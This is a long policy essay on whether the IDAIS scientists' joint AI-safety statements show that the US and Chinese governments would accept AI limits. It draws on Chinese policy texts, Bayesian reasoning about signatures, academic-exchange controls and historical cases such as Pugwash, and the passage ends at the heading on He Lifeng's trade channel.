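Chinese leaders now talk publicly about losing control of AI. According to MIRI, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries needed laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to ensure that "AI is always under human control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the danger with the Politburo in January, but about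 future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, adds that leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks, if at all, and that Xi gave it a prominent place.

Arcesati is not sure that Xi's wording means he shares the worries of the IDAIS signatories. "Controllable" has been a standard word in Chinese AI policy for years, and she writes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The "secure" in "secure and controllable" is ambiguous too, since the Chinese word also means "safe".

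In 2014, before anyone applied the phrase to chatbots, Chinese banking regulators told banks to buy more "secure and controllable" technology, and foreign suppliers took this as an instruction to buy Chinese products. An official who uses the same words in an AI policy may mean chips that the US government can't withhold, or a chatbot that never discusses forbidden subjects, while a Western reader may take them to mean a model that people can always switch off.

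One way to tell which meaning of "control" officials intend is to look at what they would count as a failure of the policy. If those failures include a model resisting its developers, the officials share the scientists' concern. If they are limited to leaked data, banned content or dependence on foreign suppliers, the officials are using "control" in another sense.

Xi's phrase "loss of control" is a better sign of concern about AI safety than "controllable", because it is hard to read as a call for domestic suppliers. But an essay in the party's leading theoretical journal the day before his speech suggests a broad meaning. Arcesati takes it to be about preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI, which is a wider concern than whether people can control a particular model.

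Chinese testing rules raise the same problem. China requires providers to assess and register certain AI services before offering them to the public, so on paper it has gone further than either Western government towards mandatory safety assurance. But most of the tests concern what a model will say. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT, the government-affiliated think tank, listed hazardous chemicals in a safety benchmark as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. American evaluators would instead test how much the model helps someone who wants to make a weapon. CAICT later put the term "red lines" in the category's name, which an IDAIS signatory could easily misunderstand.

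A 2024 draft from a Chinese standards committee also mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but the committee removed this from a later draft. The official view may have shifted since. In July 2025 CAICT's dean, Yu Xiaohui, publicly warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025)). After Xi's 2026 speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Lu still described the existing requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that many products are built on, as modest.

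The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate aim was to promote AI innovation and so stimulate growth. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs fits this judgement, since it opens by describing AI as "a key driving force" of technological and industrial change before it turns to risks. Premier Li Qiang, who opened the conference that produced the plan, said that development must be weighed against security risks and that the world urgently needed a consensus (Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025)). A Fudan University commentary on the chair's statement from the 2026 conference describes a similar balance, in which AI should have "ample room to develop" while remaining secure and under control. The US government's priorities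 are fairly similar, though Chinese officials mention the risks more often.

The 2025 plan overlaps with the Shanghai requests in several places. Its 13 proposals include more research into interpretability and safety, shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise, and a global framework for sharing information about threats. Concordia AI's newsletter points out that the conference issued the plan, rather than the central government directly, and that no government body has been publicly named to carry it out. MIRI attributes the plan to the foreign ministry, but according to the ministry's own page, the conference published it. The plan should therefore count for less than a regulation would. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement and had reason to welcome the overlap, which makes the newsletter's caution more convincing.

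China's support for an international body needs the same scrutiny, because the goals announced for that body in 2025 did not include checking whether anyone has crossed a red line. Official media listed the goals as cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish the body, called the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to house in Shanghai.

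Schaefer sees the organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries to Chinese technology. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand were among those at the 2026 conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). None of those countries is home to a leading AI developer. A checker who marked "international body" as endorsed would record support for a different institution from the one the scientists wanted.

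### The study of policy documents

Someone who codes these texts alone may read them too generously or too harshly, so a larger comparison by other people helps. The study by Siddiqui and colleagues is the most useful one for China and the United States. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They extracted 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or type of regulation discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries overlapped on each subject, and settled disagreements by discussion. The study left out international declarations and think-tank reports, so no dialogue's statement could directly influence the result.

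| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

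Siddiqui and colleagues find this promising, and for some purposes it is, but the strong overlap is on ordinary product quality and the value of holding meetings, which few governments would oppose. The subjects of the IDAIS statements are in the second row. On dangerous capabilities, the researchers found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but much more discussion of this in the American ones. The two governments also agree less about outside audits than they appear to. The American documents treated independent auditors as desirable in themselves, while the Chinese ones treated them as an option for companies that couldn't do the work alone. Both governments said they wanted to work with other countries on AI governance, but so broadly that the researchers couldn't tell whether they agreed on anything.

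The study's sources also make it better for comparing the two countries' AI sectors than their governments. Government bodies supplied 163 of the 189 American passages. The state and the Communist Party supplied only 82 of the 241 Chinese passages, about a third, and companies supplied nearly half. Siddiqui and colleagues reasonably include companies because they influence policy and show how regulations work in practice, but we can't learn from a white paper by Alibaba or Tencent what the Chinese government would sign.

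The other weakness is the age of the analysis. Many of the American passages came from Joe Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, after the researchers had finished. They acknowledge this prominently. The overlap on licensing and registration has probably weakened most, because it relied on the order's requirement that developers report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In the June 2026 order, Trump avoided creating any such requirement. The overlap on cyber capabilities has probably held up better.

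The data come from outside the dialogues, but the study as a whole is not independent of them because Siddiqui works for the organisation that runs IDAIS. The researchers published their definitions and described their method, so a sceptic could repeat the analysis with newer documents, preferably only those issued by the two governments.

### What governments put first at the United Nations

The other comparison covers far more countries and comes from the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

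The order of priorities was similar at the meeting itself, the first on AI to include all 193 UN member states alongside other groups. Secretary-General António Guterres listed three priorities: capacity in developing countries, then international safety standards, then environmental sustainability (UN News (2026)). The American speaker emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union's representative was closer to the scientists, calling for credible independent evidence and warning against a race to the bottom.

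This is good evidence that scientists who put safety first are not speaking for governments in general, but weaker evidence about the governments that matter most to a proposed limit on frontier AI. Brookings does not give separate rankings for the United States, Britain or China. Most UN members have no frontier developer, and a health ministry that can't afford computers has little use for a rule about self-improving models. If the result reflects the priorities of the many poorer members, it may show a difference between rich and poor countries more than one between scientists and governments. A government can also rank safety below training and equipment and still vote for safety standards.

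Experts who discussed the summer's meetings at a Brookings event later that month thought that views on AI's risks were converging across international forums. They attributed this partly to two major reports, the UN scientific panel's report and the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, a founder of IDAIS, co-chairs the panel and chairs the safety report, so the convergence is not independent of the dialogues. But he was more reserved in his UN role than in his IDAIS statements. He and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, avoided policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence.

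## Working out how much the agreement proves

Comparing a statement with official policy gives a rough estimate of how likely two governments are to accept a proposal. The signatures should then raise or lower that estimate, by an amount that depends mainly on whether the same people would have signed even if the governments were opposed.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone checking the claim converts their starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

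### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that Washington and Beijing would both accept some limit on AI, which is odds of 0.25. Organisers invite experts who already support the limit. These experts will sign with probability 0.95 if the governments would accept it and 0.85 if they would not. The second figure is slightly lower because an occasional participant has heard that a ministry is hostile and prefers not to sign. The experts' agreement multiplies the odds by 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12. This raises the odds to 0.28 and the chance to about 22%.

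Now suppose the organisers invite a mixed group, including sceptics and people who know what their governments tend to refuse. This group signs with probability 0.60 if the governments would accept the limit and 0.10 if they would not. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, so if the group signs, the chance that the governments would accept the limit rises to 60%.

| Group | Signs if governments would accept | Signs if they would not | Chance after signing | Chance after failing to sign |
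|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 0.95 | 0.85 | 22% | 8% |
| Mixed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60% | 10% |

The last column is easy to forget. A sympathetic group's signatures prove little, but its failure to sign would be significant, because it would mean that something had stopped people who wanted to agree.

Organisers might prefer the less informative group because it agrees more often. In this example, the sympathetic group would produce a statement 87% of the time and the mixed group only 20% of the time. A funder who counts statements as successes will therefore reward organisers for inviting the sympathetic group. Organisers also seldom issue a press release when a meeting fails to reach agreement, so the public hears about a biased selection of meetings.

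Nobody can measure these probabilities, but the earlier checks narrow the range of plausible values. If most participants had already signed a similar warning, as at least 20 of 28 had in Shanghai, they would probably sign regardless of what the governments thought. If participants score 4 or 5 for distance from power, the two probabilities should be close together, because what a government wants has little effect on people who rarely hear from it.

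If the sympathetic group's second probability were 0.70 instead of 0.85, its signatures would still raise the chance only to 25%. If the mixed group's were 0.30 instead of 0.10, the result would fall from 60% to 33%. The conclusion that a sympathetic group's agreement proves little is therefore fairly robust to such changes, but how much a mixed group's agreement proves depends on how hard its members really are to persuade.

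The starting chance often affects the result more than the signatures do. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in September 2026 world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations, and Trump and Xi discussed it during Xi's three-day visit to the White House. If such news led a checker to raise the starting chance from 20% to 40%, a statement from the sympathetic group would then add less than three percentage points.

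### Why five statements may be worth little more than one

IDAIS has issued five statements, but they are probably not five independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent, and multiplying the odds by 1.12 for each, would raise the chance from 20% to about 30%.

That calculation is valid only if the statements are independent, meaning that once we know what the governments would accept, knowing that one statement was signed doesn't help us predict whether the next will be. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, works through a case where independence holds. Two witnesses report evidence for a hypothesis and one reports evidence against it, and the weights of the three reports can be added.

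Later statements add less evidence when the same people sign them. If everyone who signed the first statement were certain to sign the next four, the probability of all five would be the same as that of the first alone, which is 0.95 if the governments would accept and 0.85 if they would not. The ratio would still be 1.12, and the chance that the governments would accept would still be 22%. For example, Geoffrey Hinton signed in Beijing and again six months later in Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. His second signature was unsurprising given his first.

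Real meetings fall between these extremes, because they include some new people and produce texts with different requests. A repeat signature can also be informative if something has changed since the last one. If a Chinese scientist signed again after the authorities had publicly attacked the idea of red lines, that would be new evidence about the scientist, though not necessarily about the government.

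Repeated agreement can lower confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show this with police line-ups. Witnesses make mistakes, so a long run of unanimous identifications suggests that something is wrong with the line-up. The paper uses an experiment in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and estimates that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

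Gunn and colleagues find the same reasoning in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, acquitted any defendant whom every judge had voted to condemn. Like scientists at a three-day meeting, judges talk to one another, which is partly why Gunn and colleagues warn that their figures for the court are only illustrative.

The same thing can happen to a mixed group. Suppose, again with invented figures, there is a 10% chance that the organisers of an apparently mixed series quietly made sure everyone would agree. If they did, the group signs with probability 0.95 whatever the governments think.

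| Statements signed in a row | Chance that both governments would accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 32% |

After the second statement, each new agreement makes the hidden selection more likely. Even if the governments were willing, a truly mixed group would have only about an 8% chance of signing five statements in a row. An occasional failure to agree would therefore make the agreements more convincing.

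The selection of IDAIS participants is visible, since anyone can look up what each had already signed, and one would expect people selected this way to agree on a series of statements.

### When taking part requires permission

So far the example has treated participants as private individuals. Defenders of the dialogues reasonably object that scholars in China often need official permission to meet foreigners, so their participation is evidence about the state as well as about them.

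The process is called *shenpi* (review and approval). Zhang's *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022) describes how it has spread to activities that used to be unregulated, including interviews with foreign media and events in China that foreigners organise. Since 2020, several universities have required scholars to apply 15 days before attending a foreign webinar. Jia Qingguo, an international relations professor at Peking University, complained in 2021 that some institutes wanted a detailed report after each meeting and didn't let their experts see the same foreigner more than twice a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*.

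Companies now face controls too. Some leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before they go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by a Taiwanese news site in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The requirement now also covers the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop people who have broken technology export rules from leaving China, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

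The best evidence of official approval for a particular AI statement comes from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* reproduces a news report that described the presence of Chinese officials as "a signal of tacit official endorsement". The organisers' account of the officials' enthusiasm also suggests approval. Officials met these scientists knowing what the text said, so the scientists had more than permission to travel.

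To see how much this could matter, we need to consider the two governments separately. We keep the 20% chance that both would accept the proposal, and assume that Beijing's own chance of accepting it is 50%. We also assume that Beijing lets its scholars sign 90% of the proposals it would accept. How much their signatures show then depends on how often it lets them sign proposals it would reject.

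| How often Beijing permits a text it would reject | Chance that Beijing would accept | Chance that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 21% |
| 30% | 75% | 30% |
| Never | 100% | 40% |

These invented figures cover permission alone. The sympathetic group's own willingness to sign would add two or three points to the last column.

Permission can therefore be much stronger evidence than the signatures themselves, so the reply is serious. But even if permission proved that Beijing would accept the proposal, the chance that both governments would accept it would be only 40%, because American professors don't need Washington's approval to sign.

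For computer scientists, Zhang's evidence suggests something closer to the first row than the last. He finds that the controls on natural scientists aim to stop leaks of classified technology and data, and that officials worry much less about their opinions. The approval may not come from the state at all. In a reform around 2019, the education ministry let 75 universities approve their own scholars' foreign trips, though not their attendance at international conferences. Other limits came from Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption. A 2015 document, for instance, limited visiting groups to six people and stays in one country to five days. Approval of a trip may therefore show only that whoever approved it saw no risk of leaked secrets or wasted public money.

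Officials pay more attention to what social scientists and think tanks say, so permission for a governance scholar such as Xue Lan to take part is better evidence of the government's position. But Zhang explains that Beijing expects such scholars to improve China's image abroad. It might welcome a signature that makes China look responsible without intending to accept the limit. Also, the rules he describes concern contacts with foreigners, and permission to attend a meeting doesn't prove that anyone approved its final text.

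### Fifteen years of permitted nuclear talks

A government can permit talks for years without moving towards agreement, as an older series of dialogues on nuclear weapons shows. Chinese and American experts, officials and military officers met from 2004 to 2019. The American government paid for the meetings, and one of the two Chinese partner organisations was affiliated with the armed forces. Santoro and Gromoll report in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) that serving officers from China's missile force eventually attended and sometimes presented papers. These participants would rate highly on the scales used for AI dialogues.

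One of Washington's main aims was to move on to official talks. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants openly supported this, but Beijing kept refusing, and one of them said it "was not listening to us". After repeated American requests, the Chinese side began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. Permission for unofficial talks was then part of the case against official ones, so it would have a likelihood ratio below 1 as evidence that Beijing was willing to hold official talks.

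Santoro and Gromoll took part in these meetings, and Santoro helped organise them, so they had little reason to play down what the meetings achieved. Their account needs qualifying, though, because the two armed forces did hold an official nuclear dialogue in Washington in 2008, according to China-US Focus. It stopped when China objected to American arms sales to Taiwan.

Unlike in the nuclear case, the two governments are now holding official talks on AI. The nuclear case is still a useful warning, because Beijing refused even to talk, which is a much smaller step than accepting a limit on its own weapons.

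A government's withdrawal of permission to attend may be easier to interpret than its granting of permission, but people can be absent for other reasons. Before the American side suspended the nuclear series, the Chinese participants had become less senior, China had failed to host its rounds, and no missile officers had come to the last meeting. Santoro and Gromoll wondered whether this was a protest, but they also considered travel problems and American sanctions. Absences from AI dialogues also have several possible causes. American officials told the South China Morning Post that Chinese academics had canceled exchanges because China's Ministry of State Security had warned about espionage. Academics who stay away for that reason may still agree with a dialogue's statement.

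Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers should be able to take part without worrying that later travel or exchanges will become harder. If they do have that worry, those who still come will tend to be the ones who care most about the subject, which also makes the group more like the sympathetic one in the example.

### What discussion does to people who already agree

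A meeting can also change what its participants think. Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to hold stronger views after discussing a subject. In one set of experiments, mock jurors who discussed damages often settled on a sum higher or lower than any of them had favoured alone. In another study, prejudiced students became more prejudiced after discussing racial issues, while unprejudiced students became less so.

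Part of the explanation may be what groups choose to talk about. Psychologists have found that groups spend more time discussing information that everyone already has than facts that only one or two members know. This gets worse when members want to reach a conclusion quickly, as they do when they have to finish a statement by the last afternoon.

Polarisation would make sympathetic experts more likely to sign but their signatures less informative. Suppose that, before the discussion, they would have signed with probability 0.90 if the governments were willing and 0.70 if they were not. Their signatures would have raised the chance that the governments were willing from 20% to 24%. If the discussion raises the probabilities of signing to 0.95 and 0.85, the same signatures raise that chance only to 22%.

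However, these experiments are a weak guide to a meeting of senior scientists. The mock jurors weren't specialists and had nothing at stake. An expert may move towards a stronger view for a good reason, such as a colleague's experiment. Requiring everyone's signature can also moderate a statement, because the most reluctant person can insist on weaker wording. And people who agree about one danger can disagree about much else. Greater familiarity made disagreement more open in the nuclear talks, where Chinese participants repeated the party line for several rounds and then began to contradict one another in front of the Americans.

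The IDAIS texts don't settle the question, because their requests have become more detailed but not clearly bolder. To test it properly, organisers could anonymously collect participants' private views before and after the discussion and compare them.

### What a selected group's agreement does support

Each claim has its own likelihood ratio, so a signature that is weak evidence about a government can be strong evidence about something else, such as the signer's own views. Suppose the chance that a particular Chinese scientist is seriously worried about losing control of AI is again 20% before we see the signature. If the scientist would sign a warning about this with probability 0.95 if worried and 0.05 if not, the signature raises that chance to 83%. The 0.05 is low because most people don't sign alarming statements they disbelieve.

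A joint text also shows that its authors could express the proposal in both languages. This can be difficult. The American and Chinese nuclear experts needed four or five years to reach a common understanding of basic terms. The Chinese experts disliked the word "deterrence" because to them it suggested blackmail. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) describes how the two sides stopped debating the issues for a while to draw up common lexicons. Even so, they never agreed on "strategic stability". The Americans mostly meant avoiding nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese included the whole of foreign policy. A bilingual text is therefore good evidence that a proposal can be written down for both governments, but weaker evidence that both would read it the same way.

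Agreement also shows that some experts on each side find the proposal technically sound, or at least sound enough to risk their reputations on. An official considering a limit on self-replicating systems can reasonably take this as a reason to have the idea examined. The agreement is stronger evidence if the signatories test models themselves, and weaker if they signed a finished text outside their field.

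The organisers chose which experts to ask, so the agreement doesn't show that most experts in either country share this view. It also doesn't show that a government would accept the proposal, that its armed forces would obey it, or that companies would delay a product because of it.

A journalist can report all this accurately in one sentence, such as "Chinese and Western scientists, most of whom had already warned about AI, have agreed on the wording of a proposed limit." The signatures don't support the shorter version, "China and the West agree on AI limits."

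## Tracing whether ideas from the dialogues reached governments

To find out whether a dialogue has changed what governments do, one has to trace an idea from the dialogue to a ministry. This is harder than looking up who signed a statement, because officials seldom say where they got an idea, and experts who hoped to influence policy tend to notice every sign that they succeeded.

### Theories of expert influence

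Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, spent decades running private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians. He hoped that participants would come to see the conflict differently and then bring their new views into the politics of their own side. Researchers call this second step "transfer", when ideas move from an unofficial dialogue into official policy.

Kelman argued in *Contributions of an Unofficial Conflict Resolution Effort to the Israeli-Palestinian Breakthrough* (1995) that such unofficial work had helped prepare the Oslo agreement of 1993. He said it had trained people who later took part in negotiations, supplied ideas that negotiators could use, and made the political atmosphere more open to a deal. Someone who looked only for sentences borrowed from the dialogues would miss most of these effects.

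Kelman wanted participants who had influence at home but held no office, since officials have little freedom to explore new ideas and people without influence can't pass them on. But he saw that participants who grew too close to the other side could lose their own side's trust, so he thought a coalition across a conflict should remain uneasy. By that standard, the people who have signed IDAIS statements together year after year may be too close to each other to persuade sceptics at home.

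Esra Çuhadar's *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009) compared unofficial Israeli–Palestinian talks about water with those about Jerusalem. She considered their effects on the official negotiating process separately from their effects on its results. The distinction is useful because a dialogue can prepare negotiators well for official talks that then fail, as the talks about Jerusalem did.

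In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas describes an epistemic community as a network of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. By this definition, the agreement that critics of AI dialogues complain about is what makes a group of experts an epistemic community. Haas thought such groups gain influence when leaders face an unfamiliar technical problem and aren't sure what their interests require. In earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean, he found that scientists had the most effect in countries where they had become established in government ministries.

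Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). American strategists and scientists developed a theory of arms control around 1960, the Kennedy administration adopted much of it, and Soviet experts later absorbed parts of it through contacts with Americans. Adler thought politicians chose the ideas that suited them rather than simply the best ones.

The regular IDAIS signatories probably count as an epistemic community. AI researchers as a whole don't, because they disagree in surveys about how fast AI should advance. A government that wants different advice can therefore easily find an expert to give it.

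### Four tests of influence

A checker can use the same four tests on any idea that seems to have travelled from a dialogue to a government.

If a government got an idea from a dialogue, the idea must have appeared there before the government adopted it. Adoption should be dated from the government's first recorded use of the idea, because presidents often announce at summits what their officials decided years before. An idea appearing first in a dialogue is still only weak evidence of influence, because experts make so many proposals that governments are bound to adopt a few of them anyway.

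An unusual phrase or a precise number that appears in both a dialogue's statement and a government's is much better evidence of influence than a shared general aim. For example, the White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The term clearly came from the American side, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the same day, did not adopt it and used "artificial intelligence" instead. A proposal for a hotline is harder to trace, because it could have come from anyone who knew about the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

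A dialogue participant may bring ideas into government by taking a government job, briefing a minister or joining an official delegation. The checker should record whether each person moved from the dialogue to government or the other way, because a former official who joins a dialogue may be bringing government policy to the experts.

The most important question for a checker is usually whether the government would have done the same thing without the dialogue. If experts had been giving the same advice for five years before a government suddenly changed course, something else must help explain the timing.

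### Pugwash and the test ban

The Pugwash Conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that nuclear war might end human life. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the project to build the first atomic bomb, helped run the conferences for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Many of the first participants would have counted as already sympathetic, because the invitation was a warning about nuclear war.

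The Americans who attended the Pugwash conferences were closer to power than most people who attend AI dialogues. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow both went to the Moscow conference in late 1960. Within weeks, Wiesner was John F. Kennedy's science adviser and Rostow was his deputy national security adviser. The Soviet delegates came through the Academy of Sciences and needed the Communist Party's approval, which suggests that they had some access to power as well as being supervised. A US Senate subcommittee on internal security saw only the supervision and treated the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda.

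The clearest case of an idea passing from Pugwash to a government is a proposal for checking for underground nuclear tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes on the seismometers of the time. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders suspected they would spy. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, scientists from both countries proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". That December, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year.

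This case does well on three of the tests for influence: the proposal came shortly before the offer, the device was specific, and Wiesner was in a position to explain it to the president. But Kennedy's government wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, so it needed neither inspectors nor black boxes. In Çuhadar's terms, the scientists affected the process much more clearly than the result.

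Sceptics can also explain the treaty without Pugwash. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and the public was angry about radioactive fallout. Dwight Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, and the United States and Britain had put forward a draft partial treaty in August 1962, a few days before the London meeting. Governments also had their own scientists, and an official conference of experts had studied how to detect tests in 1958. Scientists outside government had helped to alarm the public about fallout, but that influence didn't depend on Soviet and American experts agreeing in private.

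### Pugwash and missile defence

The missile defence case is stronger. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that the superpowers should limit defences against ballistic missiles. Ruina had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Gell-Mann was a leading physicist. They reasoned that if one country built a defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it, leaving both poorer and no safer. Soviet participants objected that it was perverse to treat a weapon that shoots down missiles as more dangerous than the missiles.

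The Soviet government took the same view for years. In June 1967, Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, but Kosygin rejected the idea. By the following summer, the Soviet government had agreed to negotiate about defences as well as missiles. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which at first allowed each of them only two defended sites.

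Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history based partly on Soviet sources, credits Soviet scientists with taking the American argument home and helping to persuade their leaders. Several of the Soviet scientists involved were senior members of the academy with good connections to the government. Adler's account from the American side is consistent with this. Because the idea was so unusual, its appearance in Soviet policy is better evidence of American influence than a call for peace would be.

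Two rival explanations remain. The Soviet leaders may have learned the argument directly from McNamara rather than through Pugwash, or they may have changed their minds for military reasons. The system they were building around Moscow was expensive and would have struggled against a large attack. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly let an American system go ahead, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Both explanations are probably partly right. But McNamara failed to convince Kosygin in 1967, which makes it more plausible that advice from Soviet scientists helped. Leaders can more easily accept an argument against building a defence from their own experts than from the country whose missiles the defence is meant to stop.

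The Udaipur meeting also brought together people who disagreed. The Soviet participants began by rejecting the proposal, so those who later supported it at home had already heard, and often made, the objections their own government would raise.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, at a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two presidents had jointly endorsed a limit on what AI may do.

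Unofficial talks about military AI had been going on for five years by then. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which included former defence officials and researchers from security institutions, had met in Venice a month earlier. The timing therefore allows for influence, and Chinese participants could plausibly have told officials in Beijing that the Americans seemed serious.

The origin of the American position gives less reason to think the dialogues influenced governments. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. The Lima wording was close to what Washington had been requesting for months, and Chinese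 diplomats could have learned of the request from news reports.

Colin Kahl is the most important person to have moved between government and the dialogues. He was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when it published the 2022 review, and he joined the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue after leaving office. He could explain the American position to the Chinese participants with authority. That may well have been valuable, but it took ideas from a government to a dialogue, not the reverse.

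It is still unclear why China agreed in 2024, having made no such pledge when the presidents met a year earlier. Chinese leaders may have had advice from the dialogue's participants. They may also have seen an easy way to end the Biden years on a good note. China keeps its nuclear forces under tight central control, and its leaders had no obvious wish to let a machine decide when to use them. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered. Someone who took part in the drafting could say, but until then the dialogue deserves credit only for possibly helping to bring about an agreement that was already easy for China to make.

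### How the official AI talks began

At their 2023 meeting near San Francisco, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. This led to the first official US–China talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, before the talks lapsed under Trump.

Ryan Hass, who helped to manage US policy towards China under Barack Obama and has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in his podcast with Edelman. He said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua experts had been comparing definitions and writing memos for more than four years. If they had passed on what they knew, it did not produce an agreed agenda. Hass may be a harsh judge of an administration that could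 have made more use of his group, but the two sides did not hold a second meeting, which supports his criticism.

| Date | Step | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry |
| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to start an official dialogue | Trump and Xi |
| September 2026 | First talks on AI under the trade mechanism, in New York | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng |
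| September 2026 | Agreement in Washington on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | Trump and Xi |
| November 2026 | Presidents discuss AI in Shenzhen | Trump and Xi |

The restart in 2026 began with the two presidents. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported that Guo was confirming earlier remarks by Bessent. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Bessent had both spoken about it. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* still counted the start of work on the countries' mutual vulnerabilities among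 the summit's most profound results.

In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side and that the governments hoped to meet before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The governments had not yet settled who else would attend or what they would discuss, so outside experts could still have influenced the talks at that point.

### He Lifeng's trade channel

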